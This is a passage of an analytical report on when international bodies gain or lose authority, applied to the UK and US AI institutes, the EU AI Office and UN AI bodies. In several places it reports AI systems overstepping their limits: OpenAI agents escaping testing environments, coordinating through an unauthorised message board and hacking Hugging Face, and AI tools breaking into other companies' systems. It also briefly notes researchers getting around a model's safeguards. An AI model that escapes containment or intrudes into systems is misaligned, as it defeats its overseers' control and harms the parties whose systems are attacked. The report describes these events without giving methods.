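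Governments never carried out that plan, and the Commission still rules on mergers. They did not need to, because the euro countries' finance ministers controlled the loans. The ministers, meeting as the Eurogroup, imposed their terms on Greece, according to EUobserver. Pierre Moscovici, the commissioner for finance, later called the Eurogroup "a democratic scandal".

At the WHO, governments were unhappy about the neglect of local health systems. They froze the regular budget, and major donors cut their contributions. But the WHO has six regional offices, and the governments in each region choose who runs theirs, so the director-general in Geneva could not simply order the offices to change.

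Heldt concluded that governments regain control more easily when an organisation is not fragmented, when they monitor it centrally and when they can make credible threats, such as budget cuts. By that reasoning, the Commission was easier to correct over Greece because the finance ministers followed the talks themselves and no loan could go ahead without them. Governments had a credible threat against the WHO too, but they could not find out which office was at fault by freezing the budget.

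The two tasks were also very different. Ministers could stop the Commission from softening a loan agreement because they could refuse to sign it. The WHO's members wanted its staff to do more, and withholding money is a poor way to get more work from an organisation that is already doing too little.

### Earmarking, rival bodies and withdrawal

Governments that cannot agree on how to correct an organisation may act separately. Many now earmark their contributions for particular projects or posts. By 2018, 83% of the WHO's income came from sources other than members' compulsory dues, according to figures in Jankauskas. Not all of this money was earmarked, but it gave individual donors more influence than they would have over a budget that all members approve.

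Earmarking does not always bring an organisation under control. At the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, earmarked money paid for even some of the most important headquarters posts. Yet the office still had slack, the only such case in which governments controlled staffing. Heldt and colleagues point out that only a few donors had this control. The two bodies that formed the office in 1997 had also never fully merged, so it still had two governing commissions with separate budgets. Each donor could direct its own projects, but governments as a group had little control over the whole office.

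A more drastic remedy is to give the work to a rival body, as donors did when they replaced the WHO's AIDS programme with UNAIDS. This works only if another body can do the job, and the UNAIDS donors still needed the old agencies.

A government can also leave. UNESCO's member governments voted 107 to 14 to admit Palestine as a full member in 2011. The United States then stopped paying its dues, and it formally withdrew at the start of 2019. Heldt and colleagues present the withdrawal as a response to slack, because the US government thought the secretariat had promoted its own preferences. But the United States was punishing UNESCO for a decision that most of its member governments wanted. It rejoined in 2023, then announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

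### The blockade of the WTO Appellate Body

The United States stopped the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body without leaving the organisation. Governments set up this appeal court in 1995. It has seven seats, and three judges hear each appeal.

The WTO court's rulings were almost impossible to override, because a ruling took effect unless every WTO member agreed to reject it, including the government that had just won. But appointing judges also requires every member's consent, so a single government can leave the court without judges by blocking appointments.

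The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of one judge to the WTO's appeals court in 2016, and the Trump administration blocked all appointments from 2017. As judges' terms ended, the court shrank until it had too few members to hear new appeals. The WTO has not guaranteed a binding decision with a right of appeal since 11 December 2019, as the EU complained in EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026). The Biden administration did not lift the blockade, as Howse notes in *Unappealable but not Unappealing*.

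One dispute behind the blockade was about zeroing, a method of calculating import duties. Suppose a foreign company sells one shipment in the United States for $10 less than it charges at home, and another for $10 more. On average there is no difference. Under zeroing, officials count the second price difference as zero, so they still find $10 of underpricing and can impose a duty. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against this practice. The United States said governments had never agreed to ban it.

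The US Trade Representative's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) presents the alleged overreach as a matter of sovereignty, because the United States could be bound by rules that Congress had not approved.

Most other members want the court back. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 governments, made the 102nd proposal to fill its vacancies, and the United States again refused. The United States said it had identified 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019 (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026).

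Panels still issue first rulings in disputes, but a government that loses can block the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. The United States did this itself in February 2026 after losing a case about tax credits, as Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*. Some governments have agreed to use arbitration instead for appeals in disputes with one another, but the United States has not joined them.

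Talks on reforming the dispute settlement system have made little progress. In September 2026 members agreed that they needed to relearn its history, according to Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026). At later sessions they discussed other ways of settling disputes and whether to make panel rulings final. USTR had said in April that members should first consider whether a reformed system was possible.

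The case is strong evidence that one government can disable an international body if the rules give it a veto over something the body needs. It is weaker evidence of slack, because about four-fifths of the WTO's members want to restore the court. The United States succeeded because the WTO's rules let it block with only its own vote. At the IAEA, it needed other members' votes to block Mohamed ElBaradei's third term and could not find enough.

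Judging by the US government's own complaints, the pressure did not make the judges more obedient either. Its examples of overreach run to 2019, two years after it began blocking every appointment. This fits Alter's view that threats do little to change what a trustee decides.

### Conditions that favour expansion

Crises are the hardest condition to judge. *COVID‐19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations* proposes that organisations with more authority and staff can turn a crisis to their advantage. But Angelou, in *Swimming against tide*, says it is well documented that international officials tend to follow governments during crises. These claims can both be true if a crisis first changes what governments want, as Iraq's secret weapons programme changed what they wanted from the IAEA.

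The checklist covers growth that governments welcomed as well as growth they resisted. No condition is enough by itself.

| Condition | Evidence that it helps | Evidence of its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing the body takes wide agreement, and governments are divided | Nobody could assemble the votes to undo the European Court of Justice's founding rulings | Deadlock disabled the Appellate Body, which needed new judges |
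| The secretariat controls its own staffing | Heldt and colleagues found slack in 10 of 11 such cases, against 1 of 6 others | The FAO controlled its staffing but showed little slack |
| Outsiders can help the body without governments' permission | Private lawsuits extended the reach of European law | The World Food Programme gave outsiders wide access without slack |
| The body already has broad legal powers | The Commission opened telephone markets under an existing treaty article | Vague mandates alone made little difference at the UN |
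| Officials know things that governments need to know | Donors let six agencies design UNAIDS | Governments rarely needed the Commission's help to negotiate treaties |
| A shock changes what governments want | The IAEA gained wider inspection powers after 1991 | Governments refused to commit to nuclear safety reviews after Fukushima |
| Officials want a larger role | UNHCR's first leaders sought work outside Europe | Walter Hallstein's ambition ended in defeat |
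| Powerful governments have little at stake | Ministers paid little attention to the single market before the Commission's plan | Finance ministers took charge when their own loans to Greece were at risk |
| Money comes from several sources | Voluntary funds let the IAEA expand its security work despite some members' doubts | Donors can earmark their money or stop giving |

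## Could AI safety institutes enlarge their own role?

Several conditions that help secretariats expand their powers depend on disagreement among member governments. AI safety institutes mostly lack this advantage because each is a national agency that answers to one government.

In the voting model, a secretariat that answers to five governments can choose any policy from 1 to 9 if all five must agree to overrule it. An institute that answers to a single government has much less room. Suppose that government wants 3. If it can overrule the institute without any trouble, the institute can choose only 3 without being overruled. If the government dislikes the trouble of overruling as much as a policy one step from its ideal, the institute can choose anything from 2 to 4. To gain more room, the institute must become harder to do without, keep its work hidden or change what the government wants.

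An AI safety institute may find allies inside its own state, since ministries compete and, in the United States, Congress can fund an agency that the president would rather ignore. But it cannot count on the kind of deadlock that protected the European Court of Justice.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a taskforce that had £100 million to spend. Its scientists test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. By 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, partly to develop technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

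No law sets out the AI Security Institute's powers. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would turn it into an independent body and make companies' testing promises legally binding. Two years later the institute still describes itself as a directorate of the science and technology department, and companies still choose whether to submit their models.

Kyle gave the institute its current name in February 2025 and told it to concentrate on serious security risks, including crime, and to leave aside bias and freedom of speech. The institute complied, but this is weak evidence that the government controls it, because it already worked mainly on security dangers and its staff may have complied because they agreed.

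The institute is also unusually close to the prime minister. Until September 2026, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Such ties give the institute influence but make it hard for staff to pursue aims the prime minister does not know about.

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they were very uncertain (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham quoted them to a parliamentary committee the next day and called for a G20 agreement on AI (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The institute's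 role grew at the same time. It is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

This looks like officials defining a problem and then being given part of the job of solving it, although Burnham's government was already moving in the same direction. Seven weeks before the letter, Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reported that the government was preparing to call for international regulation. The October funding for technical standards also came before the letter. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter was dated, and he himself asked the institute to publish it.

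The letter is therefore better evidence that the institute is useful to the government than that it changed the government's mind. The institute may have changed the government's mind earlier, since informing ministers about AI has been its job from the start.

### The US centre

The US AI Safety Institute also dates from November 2023. President Joe Biden's officials set it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in 2024 but did not establish it by law. Its early work supported an executive order on AI safety that Donald Trump revoked on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

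That June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would still make voluntary agreements with companies, but it would concentrate on national security risks, assess foreign models and resist foreign rules that burdened American firms. This was a sharper change than the British one, and no law protected the centre from it.

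The centre still gained access to more models. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. But in June an executive order created a separate voluntary scheme, under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Trump chose the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to lead the scheme and gave NIST only a consultative role.

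The same month, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026). Its head, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Collins found no stated reason (*Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, 2026). ABC News reported that by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026).

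The centre also had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump had announced in September that he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence", according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

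A crisis did not help the centre either. In late July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. Within days the White House finalised voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). But the White House was running the process itself and shared little about it. It had still not released the testing framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November its cyber director's office refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

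### The restrictions of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic concluded that it had to shut them down for everyone. If the centre had been quietly gaining authority over released models, it would probably have had a part in this decision.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) describes a different route. Amazon's researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Lutnick's letter followed after about a day of hurried discussions. Neither the warning nor the order came from the centre, although it belonged to Lutnick's department and had a testing agreement with Anthropic.

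The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). The centre's staff may have helped with that review, but the power to restrict the models came from export-control law, which politicians could use without the centre's agreement.

Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with emergency powers and safeguards against political or industry control. The agency would be much stronger than the centre. It would also answer to both Congress and the president, which might give it some of the freedom that agents with multiple principals have. But its powers would come from a new law, and the centre's officials could not create them by interpreting their present task more broadly.

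### A network without a secretariat

The institutes might gain more freedom by working together. In May 2024 the EU and ten countries agreed in Seoul to launch a network of AI safety institutes, according to the Council of the EU's *International summits addressing artificial intelligence*. The network held its first meeting in San Francisco that November.

The network's main activity has been joint testing. In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and compared results. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and dropped "safety" from the group's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK institute became the coordinator.

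The network's members do its work with their own people, so it has no separate staff who could develop their own aims. It also has no founding treaty, and a government that dislikes its direction can simply stop taking part.

The network of institutes could still strengthen its members in dealings with their own governments. A minister can dismiss a worrying result from one institute more easily than the same result from ten. Shared methods also make it harder for a government to tell its institute to use a weaker test without anyone noticing. Both effects depend on the institutes being free to publish, which the US centre no longer seems to be.

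### How a test could become a rule

Expertise is the first reason the institutes might be able to expand their role. Few people outside the AI companies know how to test an advanced model, and ministers cannot easily check the companies' claims. The institutes also deal directly with the laboratories. The UK institute, for example, has a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

Institutes can do some of this work without anyone's permission, because anyone can download and test an open-weight model. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Officials can publish such findings to draw attention to a problem before ministers ask about it.

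A test could gradually acquire the force of a rule.

1. An institute designs a test for its own use.
2. It gives the method away, and other testers adopt it because this is cheaper than designing their own. The UK institute began doing this in 2024 with Inspect, its testing software.
3. Companies publish their results, and customers come to expect them.
4. Governments endorse the test as a standard.
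5. A law, a public contract or an insurer requires models to pass it.

Officials can take the first two steps on their own authority. In doing so, they make choices that are hard to undo, such as which abilities count as dangerous and how well a model must perform to cause concern. Barnett and Finnemore meant this kind of power when they wrote about classification.

The later steps depend on people outside the institute. NIST's staff wrote a cybersecurity framework, published in 2014 as voluntary guidance, which became compulsory for federal agencies only when Trump ordered them to use it in 2017. Similarly, the UK institute's standards will reach the fourth step only if G20 governments accept them.

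Another body may also write the standard. In July 2026 NIST launched a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). NIST's tests could become the American standard even if the centre loses influence. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise also wanted independent testers besides the institutes. Having more testers makes each government less dependent on its own institute.

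### Why companies and governments can still refuse

An institute cannot test a closed model without access to it. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK institute, the first time it had done so (Jones 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Butcher reported in October that the White House was reversing a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. The block may explain why Anthropic did not submit the model. If so, the UK institute needs consent from the US government as well as from the companies.

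Voluntary access also gives an institute a reason to avoid harsh public reports. Suppose free expert testing is worth 3 units to a company, and a damaging public report would do it 5 units of harm. The company will submit its model only if it thinks the chance of such a report is below 60%. An institute that publishes more bad news may therefore receive fewer models to test. It can reassure companies by keeping results private, but it then gives up its best means of influencing the public.

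Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder. Companies may share less with an adviser they expect to become their regulator. An institute that asks for more power could therefore lose the access that makes it valuable, unless it gets a legal right to test their models at the same time.

Governments may come to depend on the companies too. Britain is giving £100 million to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the institute. OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab could find it awkward to criticise firms that provide so much of what it needs.

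The British and American institutes can be roughly compared, since both had rare expertise, voluntary agreements and the same alarming technology to study. Burnham's government wanted international rules and gave its institute more money and a larger task. Trump backed industry self-regulation, and other agencies took the lead on testing. This fits the view that governments permit only the growth they want, but it isn't conclusive, because the UK institute was also much larger and may have been harder to push aside.

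### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office can do much more when a company refuses to cooperate. The European Commission created it inside its digital policy department in January 2024, by its own decision and without needing a vote of governments. But the Office's most important powers come from the AI Act, which governments and the European Parliament adopted later that year.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which companies can adapt to many uses. It does so through its AI Office, which had more than 125 staff in 2025.

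- The Office can demand documents and information from a developer.
- It can test a model itself if the documents do not settle whether the developer is complying, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk.
- The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million.

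A developer that refuses to let the Office test its model also risks a fine. The Office therefore doesn't have to choose, as the UK institute does, between publishing bad news and keeping its access to models.

The Act leaves some room for growth. Its strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The Commission can change this threshold, and the change takes effect unless the Parliament or a weighted majority of governments objects, normally within three months. If governments cannot agree to object, they let the change stand, as they do with the European Court of Justice's rulings. Outsiders can also help. Companies that build on a model may complain to the Office about its developer, and a panel of scientists can alert the Office to dangerous models.

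The Office has already helped to make voluntary commitments firmer. It organised the drafting of a code of practice in 2025, and companies that sign the code can use it to show they are obeying the Act. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to comply with the Act.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed expanding the Office's role to include supervising AI products whose maker also developed the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The Act had left most of this work to national authorities. The proposal was part of a package, the Digital Omnibus, that needed the consent of governments and the Parliament. When they finalised the package in 2026, they also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, which make up much of the Act, by 16 months.

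The Office is not independent of the Commission, which legally holds the enforcement powers. Commissioners can reorganise the Office or decline to fine a company for political reasons. If the Office expands, it will do so as part of the Commission, which has decades of experience in using existing laws to extend its powers.

The table applies the checklist to all four bodies. Unlike the others, the AI Office has legal powers and is backed by a law that is hard to repeal.

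| Condition that favours expansion | UK institute | US centre | International network | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal takes wide agreement, and governments are divided | No, one government decides | No, the administration can redirect it | No, members can stop taking part | Yes for the AI Act, but the Commission can reorganise the Office |
| Controls its own staffing | Partly, as part of a ministry | Little, and it has no permanent head | No separate staff | Partly, under Commission rules |
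| Outsiders can help without governments' permission | Partly, but companies can withhold models | Partly, through voluntary agreements | Only through its members | Yes, through complaints and scientific alerts |
| Has broad legal powers | No | No | No | Yes |
| Knows things that governments need to know | Yes | Yes, but other agencies have expertise too | Some, through its members | Yes, and it can demand information |
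| A shock changes what governments want | Yes, fear of losing control of AI | Yes, but other bodies took the lead | No clear effect yet | Mixed, since lawmakers delayed some rules |
| Officials want a larger role | Yes, it aims to shape global policy | Unclear | Members want different things | Yes, the Commission asked for more powers |
| Powerful governments have little at stake | No | No | Partly, while it only compares methods | No |
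| Money comes from several sources | Mainly one government | Mainly one government | Members pay for their own work | Mainly the EU budget |

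## Could a UN AI office enlarge its role, and would governments let it?

A UN office for AI would answer to 193 governments. Disagreement among them could stop it from getting new powers or more money, though answering to so many might also give it freedom to act that national institutes lack. The UN's existing AI bodies can publish reports, give advice and hold meetings, but they can't inspect a laboratory or give orders to a company.

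### What governments created

In October 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres set up an expert advisory group on AI, and the office of his technology envoy served as its secretariat. The group's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, was published in September 2024 and made seven proposals, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund for poorer countries and a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat that would report to the Secretary-General.

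A few days later, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. They accepted the panel and the dialogue but did not create a separate AI office. Instead, the technology envoy's office became the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies at the start of 2025. It coordinates the UN's work on digital technology in general. The change gave officials a more secure position within the UN but no authority over AI developers.

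Governments then spent months negotiating the terms for the other two bodies, with Costa Rica and Spain leading the talks. The United Nations' timeline of the talks, *AI Panel and Dialogue*, lists a first full draft in March 2025 and five readings by mid-May. The June version gave less detail about both bodies than earlier versions, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. Later that month, negotiators explicitly limited the text to non-military uses of AI, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The General Assembly adopted the final version in August.

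| Body | Task | Who writes its documents | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies | Coordinates UN digital work and advises the Secretary-General | Its own officials | Part of the UN Secretariat |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Publishes one summary report a year, with briefs on particular subjects | Its 40 members | No staff of its own; the Secretariat helps "within existing resources" |
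| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Brings governments, companies and others together for up to two days a year | Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country | The same arrangement as the Panel |

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the rules for the Panel and the Dialogue. Panel members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. UN employees cannot join. The Panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can describe a danger but should not tell governments how to respond. The Assembly may reconsider both bodies' terms at its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027.

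These controls resemble the ones governments placed on the refugee agency in 1950, including the early review. Funding is the tightest control. States, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions, as donors do to the IAEA's security fund, but must do so publicly. An AI company could therefore help fund the Panel that assesses its products, though suspicious governments would at least know about the contribution.

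The UN Secretariat also has less control over drafting than UNEP's staff had in the Caribbean. Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia chaired the first Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, and issued an 18-page summary that September. UN staff may have helped write it, but the two diplomats were responsible for it.

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3–4 May 2027. Its co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, which would feed into the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact. According to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), an article from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, the main difficulty is that including every country makes the process legitimate but also makes agreement harder. Child protection was among the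 most frequent subjects in the first Dialogue. Governments could agree on that and still disagree about whether anyone should inspect advanced models.

### Have UN officials exceeded their mandates?

Guterres has pushed for a larger UN role since at least June 2023, when he said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. He acknowledged that only member states could create one. In September 2026, days before the Assembly's annual session, he named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and growing inequality.

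The Assembly established the Panel by resolution, although the idea had come partly from the group Guterres appointed. Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes him as having established it. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, some governments had already backed an international scientific report on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN Panel. An international assessment of AI would therefore have existed without Guterres, but it might not have belonged to the UN or given developing countries as many seats.

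His influence over the Panel's membership is easier to trace, because the resolution required him to recommend the 40 members. This is similar to the European Commission's power to propose, though weaker, since a government that disliked one candidate had to weigh that objection against the value of the whole list. Ukraine, for example, supported the Panel but abstained when the Assembly appointed its members in February 2026. According to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, Ukraine's delegate had "serious reservations" about a Russian nominee's links to state institutions. The Assembly approved the list by a large majority, over strong American objections.

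The Panel's most striking initiative so far is a brief on AI agents, published as the Assembly's session opened in September 2026. According to the brief, as summarised in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), agents built by OpenAI had escaped from their testing environments that July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

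The Panel probably did not exceed its mandate by publishing this. Governments in the Assembly had given it discretion to issue "thematic briefs as it deems necessary", although a strict reader could argue that these belong inside the annual report. The Panel's task is to analyse existing research, and OpenAI had already disclosed the incident. The Panel also described what happened without telling governments to regulate OpenAI.

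We cannot tell whether the brief changed any government's position. Company disclosures had made the basic facts public, and more than 20 leaders were already preparing to call for stronger controls. The brief may matter more to governments that have no AI institute and cannot easily judge a company's account themselves.

Bengio also addressed the Security Council on 23 September. He warned of a danger that "none can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Speaking to the Council, which deals with threats to peace, did not necessarily take him outside the Panel's mandate. The mandate excludes military AI, but losing control of a civilian AI system is not a military use. A member government, France, had also organised the meeting and given Bengio the platform.

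So far the office has taken initiative, but there is little evidence that it has acted against the General Assembly's wishes. American officials object to some of the work, but the office answers to the Assembly as a whole, which voted for the Panel.

### What a new Secretary-General could change

Guterres's second term ends on 31 December 2026. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the recommendation of the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a candidate. The United States therefore has far more control over who leads the Secretariat than over who sits on the Panel.

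A candidate for Secretary-General who openly promised to build a strong AI agency would risk an American veto. That risk does not guarantee a passive Secretary-General, since candidates can change their priorities after taking office. Permanent members of the Security Council also consider many other issues when deciding whether to veto a candidate.

The next Secretary-General will not need a new mandate to choose who runs the digital office, convene experts on AI or speak publicly about it. Article 99 of the UN Charter also allows a Secretary-General to bring to the Security Council's attention any matter that may threaten international peace. The Council would not have to act, but after an AI disaster such a referral could force governments to take a public position.

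The handover will partly test Robert Cox's view that an organisation's growth depends heavily on its executive head. If the UN's AI work slows down in 2027 while governments' positions stay the same, that would support his view. The result will be harder to interpret if governments also change their positions, or if the Assembly rewrites the mandates during its review.

### What governments want

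The United States accepts some international discussion of AI but does not want a forum for talks to slowly acquire authority. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council on 23 September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

In a speech to the Assembly the day before, President Donald Trump had gone further and called proposals for international oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026)). Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, had already taken this position in June, when he urged countries to treat AI as an opportunity and to seek "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships between free-market economies (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

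China took the opposite position at the Council. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and developing countries to have a larger voice. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he also called for better regulation, emergency responses and cooperation across borders. He criticised exclusive "small circles" that make countries choose sides in technology, and hoped that governments would soon agree on a global framework.

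A government can support the UN as a forum without consenting to inspections. In a September 2025 statement of principles, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put equal sovereignty first and warned against stretching the idea of national security too far. A government could cite either principle to keep inspectors out of its laboratories. China told the Assembly that the Panel should treat capacity-building (helping countries develop their own skills and equipment) as a "core issue". The headline summary of The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as "not opposed" to oversight within a UN framework, a much weaker position than volunteering for it.

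China also led the creation of an alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Twenty-nine states have signed up to it, and Fu described it as the first intergovernmental organisation devoted to AI. By Stone's reasoning, having this alternative gives China more influence inside the UN. If the Shanghai body supplies training and equipment to poorer countries, they may need less from the UN. But Western governments that distrust the Shanghai body may become more willing to pay for a UN service.

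A third group of governments wants to consider a stronger institution. On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

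The signatories included Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. None of the Security Council's five permanent members was among the first signatories, and the United States and China stayed out. The word "explore" is also cautious, because governments can support a study of an institution without agreeing to fund or obey it.

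Some of the same governments are also working outside the UN. On 9 November Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration in Paris with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and several civil society groups. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and a public repository of test methods and results. The signatories expect the existing network of AI institutes to help. If they succeed, that network may do much of the technical work that a UN office could have done.

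The United States and China have also made their own narrow agreement on AI incidents. It shows that Washington, despite objecting to global governance, will accept some forms of cooperation, even with its main rival. But the UN has reason to worry that the two leading AI powers may prefer to handle an emergency between themselves.

These positions are more varied than simple support for or opposition to a UN role. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's position. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the Assembly's opening debate, up from five statements four years earlier. But a government that mentions AI may want cheaper access to it, tighter control of it or both.

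### The vote of November 2026

Russia tested support for a UN role that autumn with a draft resolution in the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and includes every member state. The draft would affirm the UN's part in bringing countries together on non-military AI and support the Panel and the Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57 in late November, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

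The reports disagree about the number of abstentions, though the draft passed on either count. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47, citing the UN's press release, while Kommersant gives 42. The higher figure would bring the total of votes and abstentions to 183, close to the totals for two other votes EconoTimes reports from the same session (183 and 184). But EconoTimes also gives 47 abstentions for one of those votes, so it may have mixed up the figures.

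Many of the 57 opponents had reasons other than hostility to the UN. The European Union, for which Ireland spoke, objected that the text broke with a previous commitment. It also accused the sponsors of trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described their objections as mainly procedural. Britain complained that the text lacked consensus. The United States had a more substantive objection, that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

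A vote against Russia's draft does not necessarily show opposition to a stronger international institution. In the clearest example, Norway's prime minister was the first signatory of September's call to explore a new institution, yet Norway voted against the draft two months later. Canada and Australia had signed the call too. All three governments may distrust the resolution's sponsor or want to settle the terms elsewhere.

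Some governments that voted in favour were not asking for more UN authority either. Mexico supported the draft but asked governments to respect the mandates they had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Cuba wanted developing countries to have a meaningful part in making both the technology and the rules. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, presented the result as a victory for countries that want a digital future without "diktat" from certain states and corporations. He was arguing against Western control of AI, and a government that agrees with him may be equally unwilling to take instructions from a UN office.

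Zambia said it abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part meaningfully in the second Dialogue. If that problem continues, the UN will struggle to keep its present promises, let alone take on new ones.

Under the UN Charter, budget decisions in the General Assembly need a two-thirds majority of those voting yes or no, so funding is harder to win than a resolution that needs only a simple majority. With 136 such votes, a coalition of 79 could pass the resolution but would be 12 short of the 91 needed to fund it. Supporters of a larger UN role would then need votes from some of the governments that voted no or abstained, and those governments could demand changes in return.

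### Would an AI agency resemble the IAEA?

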